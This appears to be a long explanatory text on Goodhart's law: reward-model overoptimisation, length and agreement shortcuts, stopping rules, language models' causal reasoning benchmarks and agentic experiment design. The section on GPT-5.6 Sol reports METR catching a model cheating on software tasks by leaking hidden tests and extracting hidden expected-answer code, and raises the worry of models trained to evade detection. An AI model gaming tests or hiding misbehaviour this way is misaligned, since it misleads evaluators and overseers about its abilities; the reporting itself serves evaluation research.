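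If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty makes the model more and more useful. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which case applied. They looked at rewards for tens of thousands of strings, some random and some written by a chat model, and searched for strings with extreme rewards. One plot was ambiguous, but overall the rewards looked light-tailed. Using the best string from the search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. A more powerful search might still find a heavy tail, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

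Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues construct a proxy that is accurate for very good and very bad answers but makes light-tailed errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. These errors are more spread out than true quality, so almost all the highest scores go to middling answers. Strong selection then ends up giving no gain in true quality. An unbiased proxy can therefore fail under strong selection even when its errors are light-tailed.

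### Beyond the familiar range

Extremal failures can happen without any noise. Suppose the quality of an answer with w hundred words is exactly 10w − w², which peaks at 500 words. In a data set of answers with 100, 200 and 300 words, quality is 9, 16 and 21. A straight line fitted to these points has a slope of 6 and is never off by more than 0.7, so a developer might reasonably conclude that each extra hundred words adds 6 points. At 1,000 words the line predicts a quality of about 63, but the true value is 0.

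Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, since more varied data or a better curve would have fixed it. They separate it from a change of regime, where even a formula that is correct for the familiar range stops applying. For example, an instrument may record wind speed accurately up to its design limit and read too low above it. Anyone who used the relationship between recorded wind and damage to choose sites would then be misled at the windiest ones. As with shortcuts, a held-out test set would not reveal either problem.

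### Longer answers that are no better

Answer length can also fail as a proxy for quality because the two can be correlated without length causing quality. In a hypothetical example from Gao and colleagues, long answers tend to be good because informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and a language model trained to get high rewards will write longer answers that are no better.

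Suppose quality equals informativeness, with mean 0 and variance 1, and length equals informativeness plus independent noise of the same variance. This is the best-of-100 calculation again. If someone asks for 100 answers and keeps the longest, its length is about 3.5 and its quality about 1.8, because long answers really are more informative on average. If someone instead pads an ordinary answer until its length is 3.5, its quality stays at 0:

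E[quality | length = 3.5] ≈ 1.8, but E[quality | do(length = 3.5)] = 0.

So selecting among answers a model already writes can bring some real improvement, while training can teach the model to pad. Gao and colleagues expected causal failures in their experiments to look much like regressional ones, and a developer cannot tell from a rising score how the model achieved it. The same problem occurred in medicine with the heart drugs in CAST, which suppressed extra heartbeats without preventing deaths.

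Intervening can also weaken a previously sound correlation. If teachers train pupils in general test-taking skills, scores may rise on two different tests, but one score will be a poorer guide to the other. In an extreme case, a teacher changes the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, because it sets the measure directly without changing what pupils learn.

Adversarial failures also involve a second party, who responds to the proxy. The traditional example, which may not have happened, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Whoever set the bounty had assumed dead cobras came from hunting. The breeders could exploit any of the other mechanisms, so past data would not have shown which one to guard against.

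### Overoptimising a reward model

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far developers could optimise against a reward model before it stopped helping. Paying people to judge answers at every stage of such an experiment is too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

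They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model to make highly scored answers more likely. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score R followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

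Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For both methods, R starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The slope is zero at the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the best-of-n curve continues to hold, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance.

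For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is more convincing than a good fit to data they had already seen. They found the reinforcement-learning curve by trying several forms, and it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

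Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores declined less. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

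Normally distributed regressional error cannot produce the decline, because the goal's expected value would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which training moves towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large proxy errors also tend to be worse, so error and quality are not independent. The two explanations are compatible, since unfamiliar answers could be both overrated and poor. Kwa and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the reward models in the 2022 experiment had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models they tested.

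A common remedy is to collect fresh human judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. If a developer does this k times at equal distances, the reinforcement-learning curve predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Retraining the reward model also leaves any regressional loss in α unchanged.

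The gold standard in these experiments was a reward model. The curves describe how one model's scores diverge from another's, not how either diverges from what people want. If labellers prefer answers that merely look right, a reward model trained on their choices will learn that preference, and the experiments had no equivalent of this error. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may have shared some errors that people would have noticed.

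### Stopping before the decline

A developer who knew where performance on the goal peaked could stop optimising there. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to find a safe stopping point without measuring the goal.

In their setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. These points form a solid with flat sides. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so each reward function has a direction in which expected reward increases fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's direction measures how much the two differ.

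In a simple example, an agent moves on a flat map where the goal increases to the north and the proxy increases to the north-east. Following the proxy also improves the goal until the agent hits a wall. If the wall runs 20 degrees south of east, moving east along it still increases the proxy, but by 0.42 per unit of distance instead of 1. It also takes the agent south, so the goal falls by 0.34 per unit. The goal and the proxy still depend on position in the same way as before, but the wall blocks every direction that would improve both.

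The stopping rule follows from the same picture. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is at most θ, the agent should stop when its proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. Above this threshold, the agent is moving within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction, and therefore within 90 degrees of the goal's, so the goal cannot fall. In the example, θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is 0.71, so the agent would stop at the wall.

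Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments with randomly chosen rewards. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The rule has to stop optimisation before the reward could fall for any goal within the angle θ, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Since the true reward did not fall in about four fifths of the experiments, the rule makes sense mainly when a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

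The stopping rule also requires knowing θ. If the real angle is larger than the value used, the agent may do as badly as one with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive direct evaluations of the goal, such as expert judgements. The proxy's training curve cannot be used instead, because it is compatible with many different goals.

### Length and agreement as shortcuts in reward models

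A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The standard method gives each answer a score r and treats

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

as the probability that the person prefers the first. The model is a classifier, so it can learn shortcuts from preference data in the way that X-ray models learned to recognise hospitals. If people tend to choose longer answers or ones that agree with them, length and agreement will help it to predict their choices. The consequences are worse than in an ordinary classifier, because developers then train a language model to produce whatever gets a high score.

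Early corrections dealt with one known feature at a time. ODIN, a method from 2024, splits the reward into a part for length and a part for quality, and uses only the quality part for training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general correction based on counterfactual invariance. A reward has this property if the score stays the same when only a spurious feature of the answer, such as its length, changes.

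Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are hard to write. Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups. They report that the method reduced all four biases they applied it to: length, agreement with the user, demographic discrimination and shortcuts based on particular concepts.

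To test agreement as a shortcut, they built a data set in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. They added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%, so a reward model could predict most preferences from the phrase alone. Because they had planted the shortcut themselves, they could measure directly whether a model had learned it.

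The penalty can also penalise a good reward. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward based only on informativeness will still give longer answers higher scores on average, even though padding an answer would not raise its score. To make average scores equal at every length, the reward would have to favour short answers for being short. A second version of the method compares scores separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones. This suits the planted phrase, which does not depend on quality within either group. It would only partly help with length, because some preferred answers are more informative than others.

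Both versions need someone to name the spurious feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with CausalRM, a method described in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one, which they call causal. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever makes the estimates accurate. Another term in the training objective limits how much information the causal part can carry, and a third ensures that the two parts together still describe the answer.

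Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics and dialogue, using language models with 7 billion parameters. They report more accurate reward models, better language models after training, and less sensitivity to length and agreement than with existing methods. Those improvements matter, but the training objective can't guarantee that the "causal" part contains only causal features. If people choose long answers for their length, then length predicts preferences, and the objective rewards keeping it in that part. The limit on information may remove length when it adds little to the other features, but nothing in the preference data identifies it as spurious.

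### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An AI system can also raise a test score by interfering with the test. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

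METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both are metric manipulation, since success no longer shows that the model could do the task. METR had three ways to treat such attempts.

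| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can have a large effect on the estimate.

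METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that cheating counts as failure, so it leaves out the uncertainty about how to count cheating, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. METR also notes that the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so another evaluator might have obtained different numbers from the same model.

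METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI, which developed the model, also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The amount of cheating detected in tests is also a proxy for how much a model cheats. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, and that OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look better. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less cheating in tests, because developers could have trained the model to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating. Finding out which had happened would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary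 pre-release evaluation does not provide.

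## Language models and agents asked for causal conclusions

A language model may correctly answer that smoking causes lung cancer because that statement appears in its training text thousands of times. This is recall. A model may also be asked to infer what causes what from evidence in the prompt, such as a table of results, or to gather evidence by deciding which measurements or experiments to make before drawing a conclusion. A test made of causal questions can mix these three abilities, so its score may be a poor proxy for the one a user needs.

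### The "causal parrots" dispute

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models were often good at identifying which of two familiar variables causes the other. The same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that such models may be "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text but cannot work out causal relationships themselves.

Two benchmarks by Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested inference more directly. CLadder describes a small causal system and its probabilities, then asks for a result that follows from them. Corr2Cause describes only correlations and asks which causal relationships they imply. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables, then C must be an effect of both. If C caused both A and B, or lay between them on a causal path, A and B would normally correlate too. The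 variables in Corr2Cause are only letters, so models can't rely on recall, and the language models of the time did little better than chance.

### The same numbers under different names

*The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026) tested whether a model's causal conclusions depend on variable names. The model received identical numerical evidence about small invented systems, once with meaningful names and once with codes. It reliably chose the correct causal structure when the names were meaningful, but often chose a wrong one or gave unstable answers when they were codes. Its explanations still seemed coherent in those cases. The difference was clearest in ambiguous cases where a raw association was misleading, as in the hypothetical hospital where treated patients died more often.

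A model can reasonably use variable names, since a column name like "severity at admission" provides information that isn't in the numbers. But a model that depends on suggestive names may fail on a new drug or in a system that works differently from familiar ones. Akiba's pilot experiment tested only one model, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

A larger experiment found that models can reason well without meaningful names when the prompt states the causal structure. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on 11 questions about an effect with two independent causes. Some versions replaced the names with random ten-character strings, and some added irrelevant sentences.

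Some of the questions test for "explaining away". Suppose that rain during the night and a sprinkler running are independent, and each has a 50% chance of happening. Each has an 80% chance of wetting the grass, and there is a 10% chance that something else wets it. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, the probability of rain is 89%. If the sprinkler was on, the probability is only 54%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. People tend to adjust too little. The students lowered their estimates by about 10 percentage points on average, and most models lowered theirs by much more. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when the question gave no information about the effect, which people often fail to do. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made many models less sensitive to random names and irrelevant text.

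These results are compatible with Akiba's because the models here did not have to infer the causal structure. The prompts gave no probabilities, so the questions had no single correct answer, and Dettki and colleagues could only check whether a model's answers fitted the structure. Most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient to produce the effect, whereas the students allowed more for unmentioned causes. In real data, an unmentioned cause may be a confounder.

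### Causal illusions

A causal illusion is a belief that one thing causes another without evidence for it. Psychologists test for it with lists of cases in which the supposed cause makes no difference. For example, 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 patients who do not take it:

ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 such lists, each with 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models from 2024 to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), and ran each list ten times.

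| Model | Average rating | Ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as some degree of illusion, which is too strict. With ten treated and ten untreated patients and a 40% recovery rate in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −43 to +43 points, so the data do not rule out an effect. Some lists concerned real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, for which a high rating is reasonable. But invented treatments such as "Glimber medicine" did not get lower ratings, and nothing in the lists justified an average rating of 75.7. The models may also avoid extreme ratings, and the researchers did not ask them to reason step by step.

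The bias was smaller in a more natural task. In an earlier paper, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave these models 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations and asked for news headlines. GPT-4o-Mini wrote a headline with a causal claim 35.4% of the time, Gemini-1.5-Pro 28.9% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet 17.5%. These counts include hedged claims, such as that one thing "might" affect another. Earlier research found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of human-written press releases, though those were not about absurd correlations.

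In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, and 100 people per task. One task describes 18 desirable and 8 undesirable actions by members of a large group, and 9 desirable and 4 undesirable actions by members of a smaller one. The ratio is the same in both groups, so Mai and colleagues expected an unbiased participant to choose a teammate from either group equally often. People chose the smaller group more than 40% of the time, while most models chose it significantly less than half the time. A similar task about investing in two companies gave similar results, except in two small models.

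An even split is a doubtful standard for this choice. Someone who starts with no view about either group and applies Bayes' rule would estimate the share of desirable actions at 19/28, or 67.9%, in the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, in the smaller one. Even that small difference is a reason to choose the larger group every time. A hundred answers from one model also share the same leaning, unlike answers from a hundred different people. In a third task, participants rated how strongly two events in an ambiguous story were connected, and the models were again more inclined than people to see a causal link. Participants didn't have to pick a side in that task, but the researchers still had to judge which rating was neutral.

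### Indirect and reversed causes

Some researchers use language models to draft causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. If a virus causes an infection and the infection causes a positive test, the graph has arrows from virus to infection and from infection to test. It has no arrow from virus to test, because the virus affects the test only through the infection.

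Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters about every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. When A affected B only indirectly, the models wrongly accepted a direct arrow from A to B 40.0% of the time. They accepted the reversed arrow 36.0% of the time when B caused A, and accepted an arrow 28.2% of the time for all other pairs without one. The models could therefore recognise related variables to some extent, but often got the type or direction of the relationship wrong.

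The models also stated at least 80% confidence for 80.8% of the indirect relationships that they mistook for direct ones, and for 84.6% of the reversed ones. Confidence calculated from token probabilities was often close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Confidence based on agreement between differently worded prompts, or between models, was better calibrated on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

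False positives matter because most pairs of variables in a large graph have no arrow between them. Suppose a graph has 100 variables, and so 9,900 ordered pairs, but only 150 arrows. A model that finds every real arrow but also accepts 28% of the other pairs will draw 2,880 arrows, 95% of them wrong. In Kumar and colleagues' largest graph, which has 186 variables, only 1.8% of the models' arrows were correct on average. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on this graph, although they did better on the other five.

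One of the biggest improvements came on a graph with only seven variables. This was also the only graph that a separate test suggested some models had seen before, so recall may explain part of the gain. The published graphs can also contain errors, and whether a cause counts as direct depends on which other variables a graph includes.

A reversed arrow in a causal graph can change the conclusion, while an unnecessary direct arrow often does little harm because it mainly adds variables to adjust for. If a treatment makes patients severely ill but a model draws the arrow from severity to treatment, an analyst who trusts the graph will adjust for severity, which is actually a mediator, and may report that a harmful treatment saves lives.

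### Numbers that recall may not supply

Even a correct causal diagram does not give the size of an effect. An analyst who knows that severity confounds treatment still needs the death rates and the share of severe cases. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models know such statistics, using ten data sets about the American population. For example, a user might ask for the probability that a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 has diabetes. The models did poorly overall.

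Plečko and colleagues point out that neither causal assumptions nor observational data are enough on their own to determine the effects of interventions. They conclude that a language model with the wrong observational probabilities cannot offer guarantees about causal effects, even if its causal knowledge is correct. This applies mainly when the model has to work out its answer from memorised population statistics. A model may instead recall the result of a randomised trial, which measures the effect directly, or calculate the rates from a data file.

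### Choosing a valid research design

When an analyst does have a data file, identification comes before estimation. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the two steps separately. It has 174 questions about 139 real data sets, drawn from 73 research papers and three textbooks. For each question, a model has to specify a research design and then calculate the effect with its standard error. One question uses a randomised trial, and each of the rest uses one of four other designs.

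| Design | Questions | What the analyst compares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | Changes over time in a treated and an untreated group | Without treatment, both would have changed by the same amount |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | Cases just above and just below a cutoff for treatment | Nothing else that affects the outcome jumps at the cutoff |
| Adjustment for recorded variables | 40 | Treated and untreated cases with the same characteristics | No unrecorded confounders |
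| Instrumental variable | 22 | Cases with different values of a variable that influences treatment | That variable affects the outcome only through treatment, and nothing confounds it with the outcome |

A causal estimate can be easy to calculate but depend on an assumption that the calculation can't test. Suppose a town lowers its speed limit and its accident rate falls from 50 to 40, while a similar town keeps its limit and its rate falls from 48 to 45. The difference-in-differences estimate is (40 − 50) − (45 − 48) = −7. This is the effect of the new limit only if the two towns' accident rates would have followed the same trend without it.

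Sawarni and colleagues tested a state-of-the-art language model as a baseline. It named the right type of design for 81% of the questions but got the full specification right for only 38%. For the full specification, it also had to identify the causal quantity, the treatment and outcome, and any details specific to the design, such as the cutoff. Its control variables had to include the necessary confounders and leave out mediators, colliders and anything else that would bias the estimate.

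The 38% reflects a strict standard, because a single mistake fails the whole specification. A model that passed each of six independent checks 85% of the time would pass all six only 38% of the time. Some failures may also be harmless, since the benchmark requires exact matches for several labels, and another analyst might defend a different specification. But the benchmark is lenient in another way, because Sawarni and colleagues chose research papers with a clear and defensible design. A model therefore never has to conclude that the data are insufficient to answer a question, which would often be the right conclusion in practice.

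### Estimating an effect with every confounder recorded

Models can do much better at estimation when someone else has handled identification. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables rather than text. Developers pretrain these models on millions of simulated data sets. The models can then use the labelled rows of a new table to predict its missing values without further training.

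To estimate an effect, Weckstein and colleagues needed two kinds of prediction: the outcome with and without treatment, μ₁(X) and μ₀(X), and the probability of treatment, π(X). One of their methods averages this expression over all the cases:

μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + A(Y − μ₁(X))/π(X) − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − π(X)).

X stands for the confounders, Y is the outcome, and A is 1 for treated cases and 0 for the rest. The last two terms correct for errors in the outcome predictions. Suppose the outcome model for the hypothetical hospital ignores severity and predicts a 25% death rate with treatment. That is 5 points too low for severe cases and 20 points too high for mild ones. Weighting by the correct treatment probabilities gives the two groups equal influence, so the average correction is −7.5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 17.5%. In large samples, the method works if either the outcome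 model or the treatment model is right, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

In the first set of simulations, Weckstein and colleagues created data with four confounders and a known effect. They measured bias as a percentage of that effect, and coverage as the share of 95% intervals that contained it. When the relationships were simple, the tabular foundation models were almost as good as a correctly specified regression, with a bias of 1% to 2% and coverage of 95% to 96%. When the relationships were complicated, the models' average bias was below 10% and their coverage was 90% to 91%, compared with 15% and 66% for the best conventional method.

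The models did worse in small samples. With 200 cases and simple relationships, the intervals from TabPFN, one of the tabular models, covered the true effect only 66% of the time when the same cases were used for prediction and estimation. TabPFN seemed to memorise who had received treatment. Cross-fitting, which uses separate cases for the two steps, helps prevent this.

These results have not gone through peer review, and the simulated tables contained every confounder by design. Better prediction makes it easier to adjust for recorded confounders, but it cannot reveal unrecorded ones.

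### The disguised job-training data

A model that correctly estimates an effect from a well-known dataset may have memorised the published answer. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, checked for this when they tested oci-agent, a tool they developed at Netflix. They used a well-known American job-training experiment, analysed by the economist Robert LaLonde, in which training raised annual earnings by $1,794 on average. In a standard test of causal methods, researchers replace the experiment's control group with people from a national survey. These people differ greatly from the trainees, so a raw comparison suggests that training lowered earnings by $15,205 with one survey and by $8,498 with another.

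To disguise the data, Chou and colleagues resampled the rows, renamed the columns and added a constant to the trainees' earnings. The constant moved the true effect by up to twice its original size in either direction. A model that analysed the data would therefore change its estimate with the shift, instead of staying close to the published answer of $1,794. With the full data in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of shift and were almost never very close to $1,794.

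This is good evidence against recitation in the disguised version, but it does not show that the estimates were causally sound. Adding $1,000 to every trainee's earnings also raises the raw difference by exactly $1,000, so an analyst who ignored confounding would pass the leakage test perfectly and still be wrong by thousands of dollars.

A separate comparison measured accuracy against the experimental result. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own analysis code, the error was not reliably smaller than the effect itself. With oci-agent's fixed statistical routines, the same model had a median error of 19% with one survey and 52% with the other. In the harder case, the tool's reviewing step refused to certify the estimate in 19 of 20 repetitions because too few survey participants resembled the trainees, and that refusal is arguably more useful than the estimate.

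The tool leaves much of the identification to a human analyst, who writes a plan listing the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. In one analysis at Netflix, Sonnet 4.6 received a plan for estimating how a new kind of entertainment affected customer retention. Without oci-agent, it chose a linear regression and wrote a polished report. Its estimate with oci-agent was a quarter as large. Early users of the new product were very different from other customers, so the tool removed people who were extremely likely or unlikely to use it. This probably reduced confounding, but it also changed the group the estimate applied to. Nobody knows the true effect, so the smaller estimate isn't necessarily better.

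### Deciding which experiments to run

In all these tests, someone else had already chosen the evidence. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes CauSciBench, a 2026 benchmark for causal analysis in scientific research, as similar in this respect. *ACED*'s own benchmark requires an agent, a language model that can take actions over many turns, to choose which experiments to run.

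In the main part of ACED, the agent has to find out why the output of a simulated system has fallen and recommend a repair. The system might be a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. It has about 25 controls. Some act on the hidden cause, while others only relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any controls to chosen values and observe 400 new units. It can run 15 experiments in total and use code to analyse the results.

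The descriptions are realistic, but ACED assigns the causal roles at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work is little help. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day, far below the best setting of 25.6. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because both depend on a hidden difference between groups of plants.

ACED grades a recommended repair by simulating it and measuring the true goal, which the agent never sees. The score is

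B = (U(repair) − U(no change)) / (U(best repair) − U(no change)),

where U is the expected value of the goal. Changing the irrigation raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If that were the best possible repair, one that reached 970 would score 0.8. A repair passes at 0.9, so it needs roughly the right dose as well as the right control. For full acceptance, the agent must also explain the cause well enough, by identifying a signal that marks it, the misleading correlations and the direction of each important control's effect.

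On a set of 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra achieved full acceptance 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. Individual runs varied a lot, with Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31%.

The second part of ACED shows that the work is much easier when someone has already posed the question. Agents can still request data and run experiments, but one set of questions is about a named relationship, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these correctly with at least one version of the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100%, although it almost never worked out what to ask in a failing system. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 98%, while Astra and Sol peaked at 94% and 92%.

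### Where the investigations failed

Each system in the repair task has one of nine causal structures. The table covers five of them and shows how often the recommended repair passed, whether or not the explanation was right.

| Structure | Correct response | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: a control improves the reported outcome but not the goal | Ignore that control | 72% | 78% | 72% |
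| Confounded reversal: the correlation has the wrong sign | Move the control the other way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Synergy: two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes: two separate causes each explain part of the loss | Fix both | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subgroup: a treatment helps some units and harms others | Treat only the right units and fix a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

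The columns are not fully comparable because Opus attempted 60 systems of each type once, whereas Astra and Sol attempted six of each type three times. Astra's 6% is therefore one success in 18 attempts. Agents may not have recognised the surrogate despite the high figures for it, because a recommendation that included the useless control could still pass if it also contained the real repair. The low figures for competing causes are easier to interpret. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes, perhaps because the improvement from the first fix made the problem look solved.

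Chen and colleagues knew what every experiment would have achieved as a final answer, so they could trace how far each investigation got. These are the shares of systems in which each model reached each stage on its first run.

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a relevant control on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Also tested in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
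| Ran a working repair | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a working repair | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control. Opus more often failed to isolate a relevant control or to try it in the helpful direction. Once an agent had run a working repair, it recommended that repair 95% of the time, so agents rarely failed to recognise success. But only 55% of working repairs came with a correct causal explanation. An agent can therefore recommend the right action but explain it wrongly, which could mislead someone who applies the explanation to another system.

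In the question-answering part, when agents had no limit on turns, they had found adequate evidence for the right answer in about a third of the investigations that ended in a wrong one. This figure depends on another language model's judgements of whether the evidence was adequate, which matched a human reviewer's on about 85% of a small sample.

### A script that ranked correlations

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script for the repair task. It takes one set of measurements and ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. This script repaired 52.8% of all 540 systems in the benchmark, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the smaller set, it repaired nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53%.

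The script uses correlations only to decide what to test first. If a correlation is spurious, changing the control will not help, and the script can test another one. If the correlation has the wrong sign, testing the control in both directions can reveal the error. The script's design also limits it. It did not repair any system with competing causes or a hidden subgroup, and it did not explain causes well.

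The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The script kept all its data, whereas an agent normally saw only the latest result and its own notes, and had to write code to look at earlier data. When the agents could see their full history, Astra's repair rate rose from 50% to 65%, but Sol's barely changed. Doubling the number of experiments raised Opus's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%. Because causal roles are random, the agents also can't use background knowledge to narrow the search, as a real investigator would. ACED therefore tests experimental method better than it predicts how these models would perform in a real greenhouse or hospital.

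## How choosing among defensible analyses produces confident findings

An analyst with a fixed set of records can't run an experiment to check a suspicious correlation, as the agents in ACED could, but can always try another analysis. Most datasets offer several ways to measure the supposed cause and the outcome, and the analyst also has to decide which cases to leave out, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Many combinations of these choices are reasonable, and they can give different answers.

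A few choices can produce over a thousand possible analyses of the same data. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) uses a survey file on immigration and attitudes to welfare, with six questions about welfare, six measures of immigration and five characteristics of each respondent that an analyst might adjust for. Choosing one question, one measure and any subset of the five characteristics gives 6 × 6 × 2⁵ = 1,152 analyses. Choices of countries, years and type of model would add more.

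### What trying twenty analyses does to a p-value

If there is no effect, a p-value below 0.05 should turn up 5% of the time. That is true of a single analysis chosen in advance. For k independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^k,

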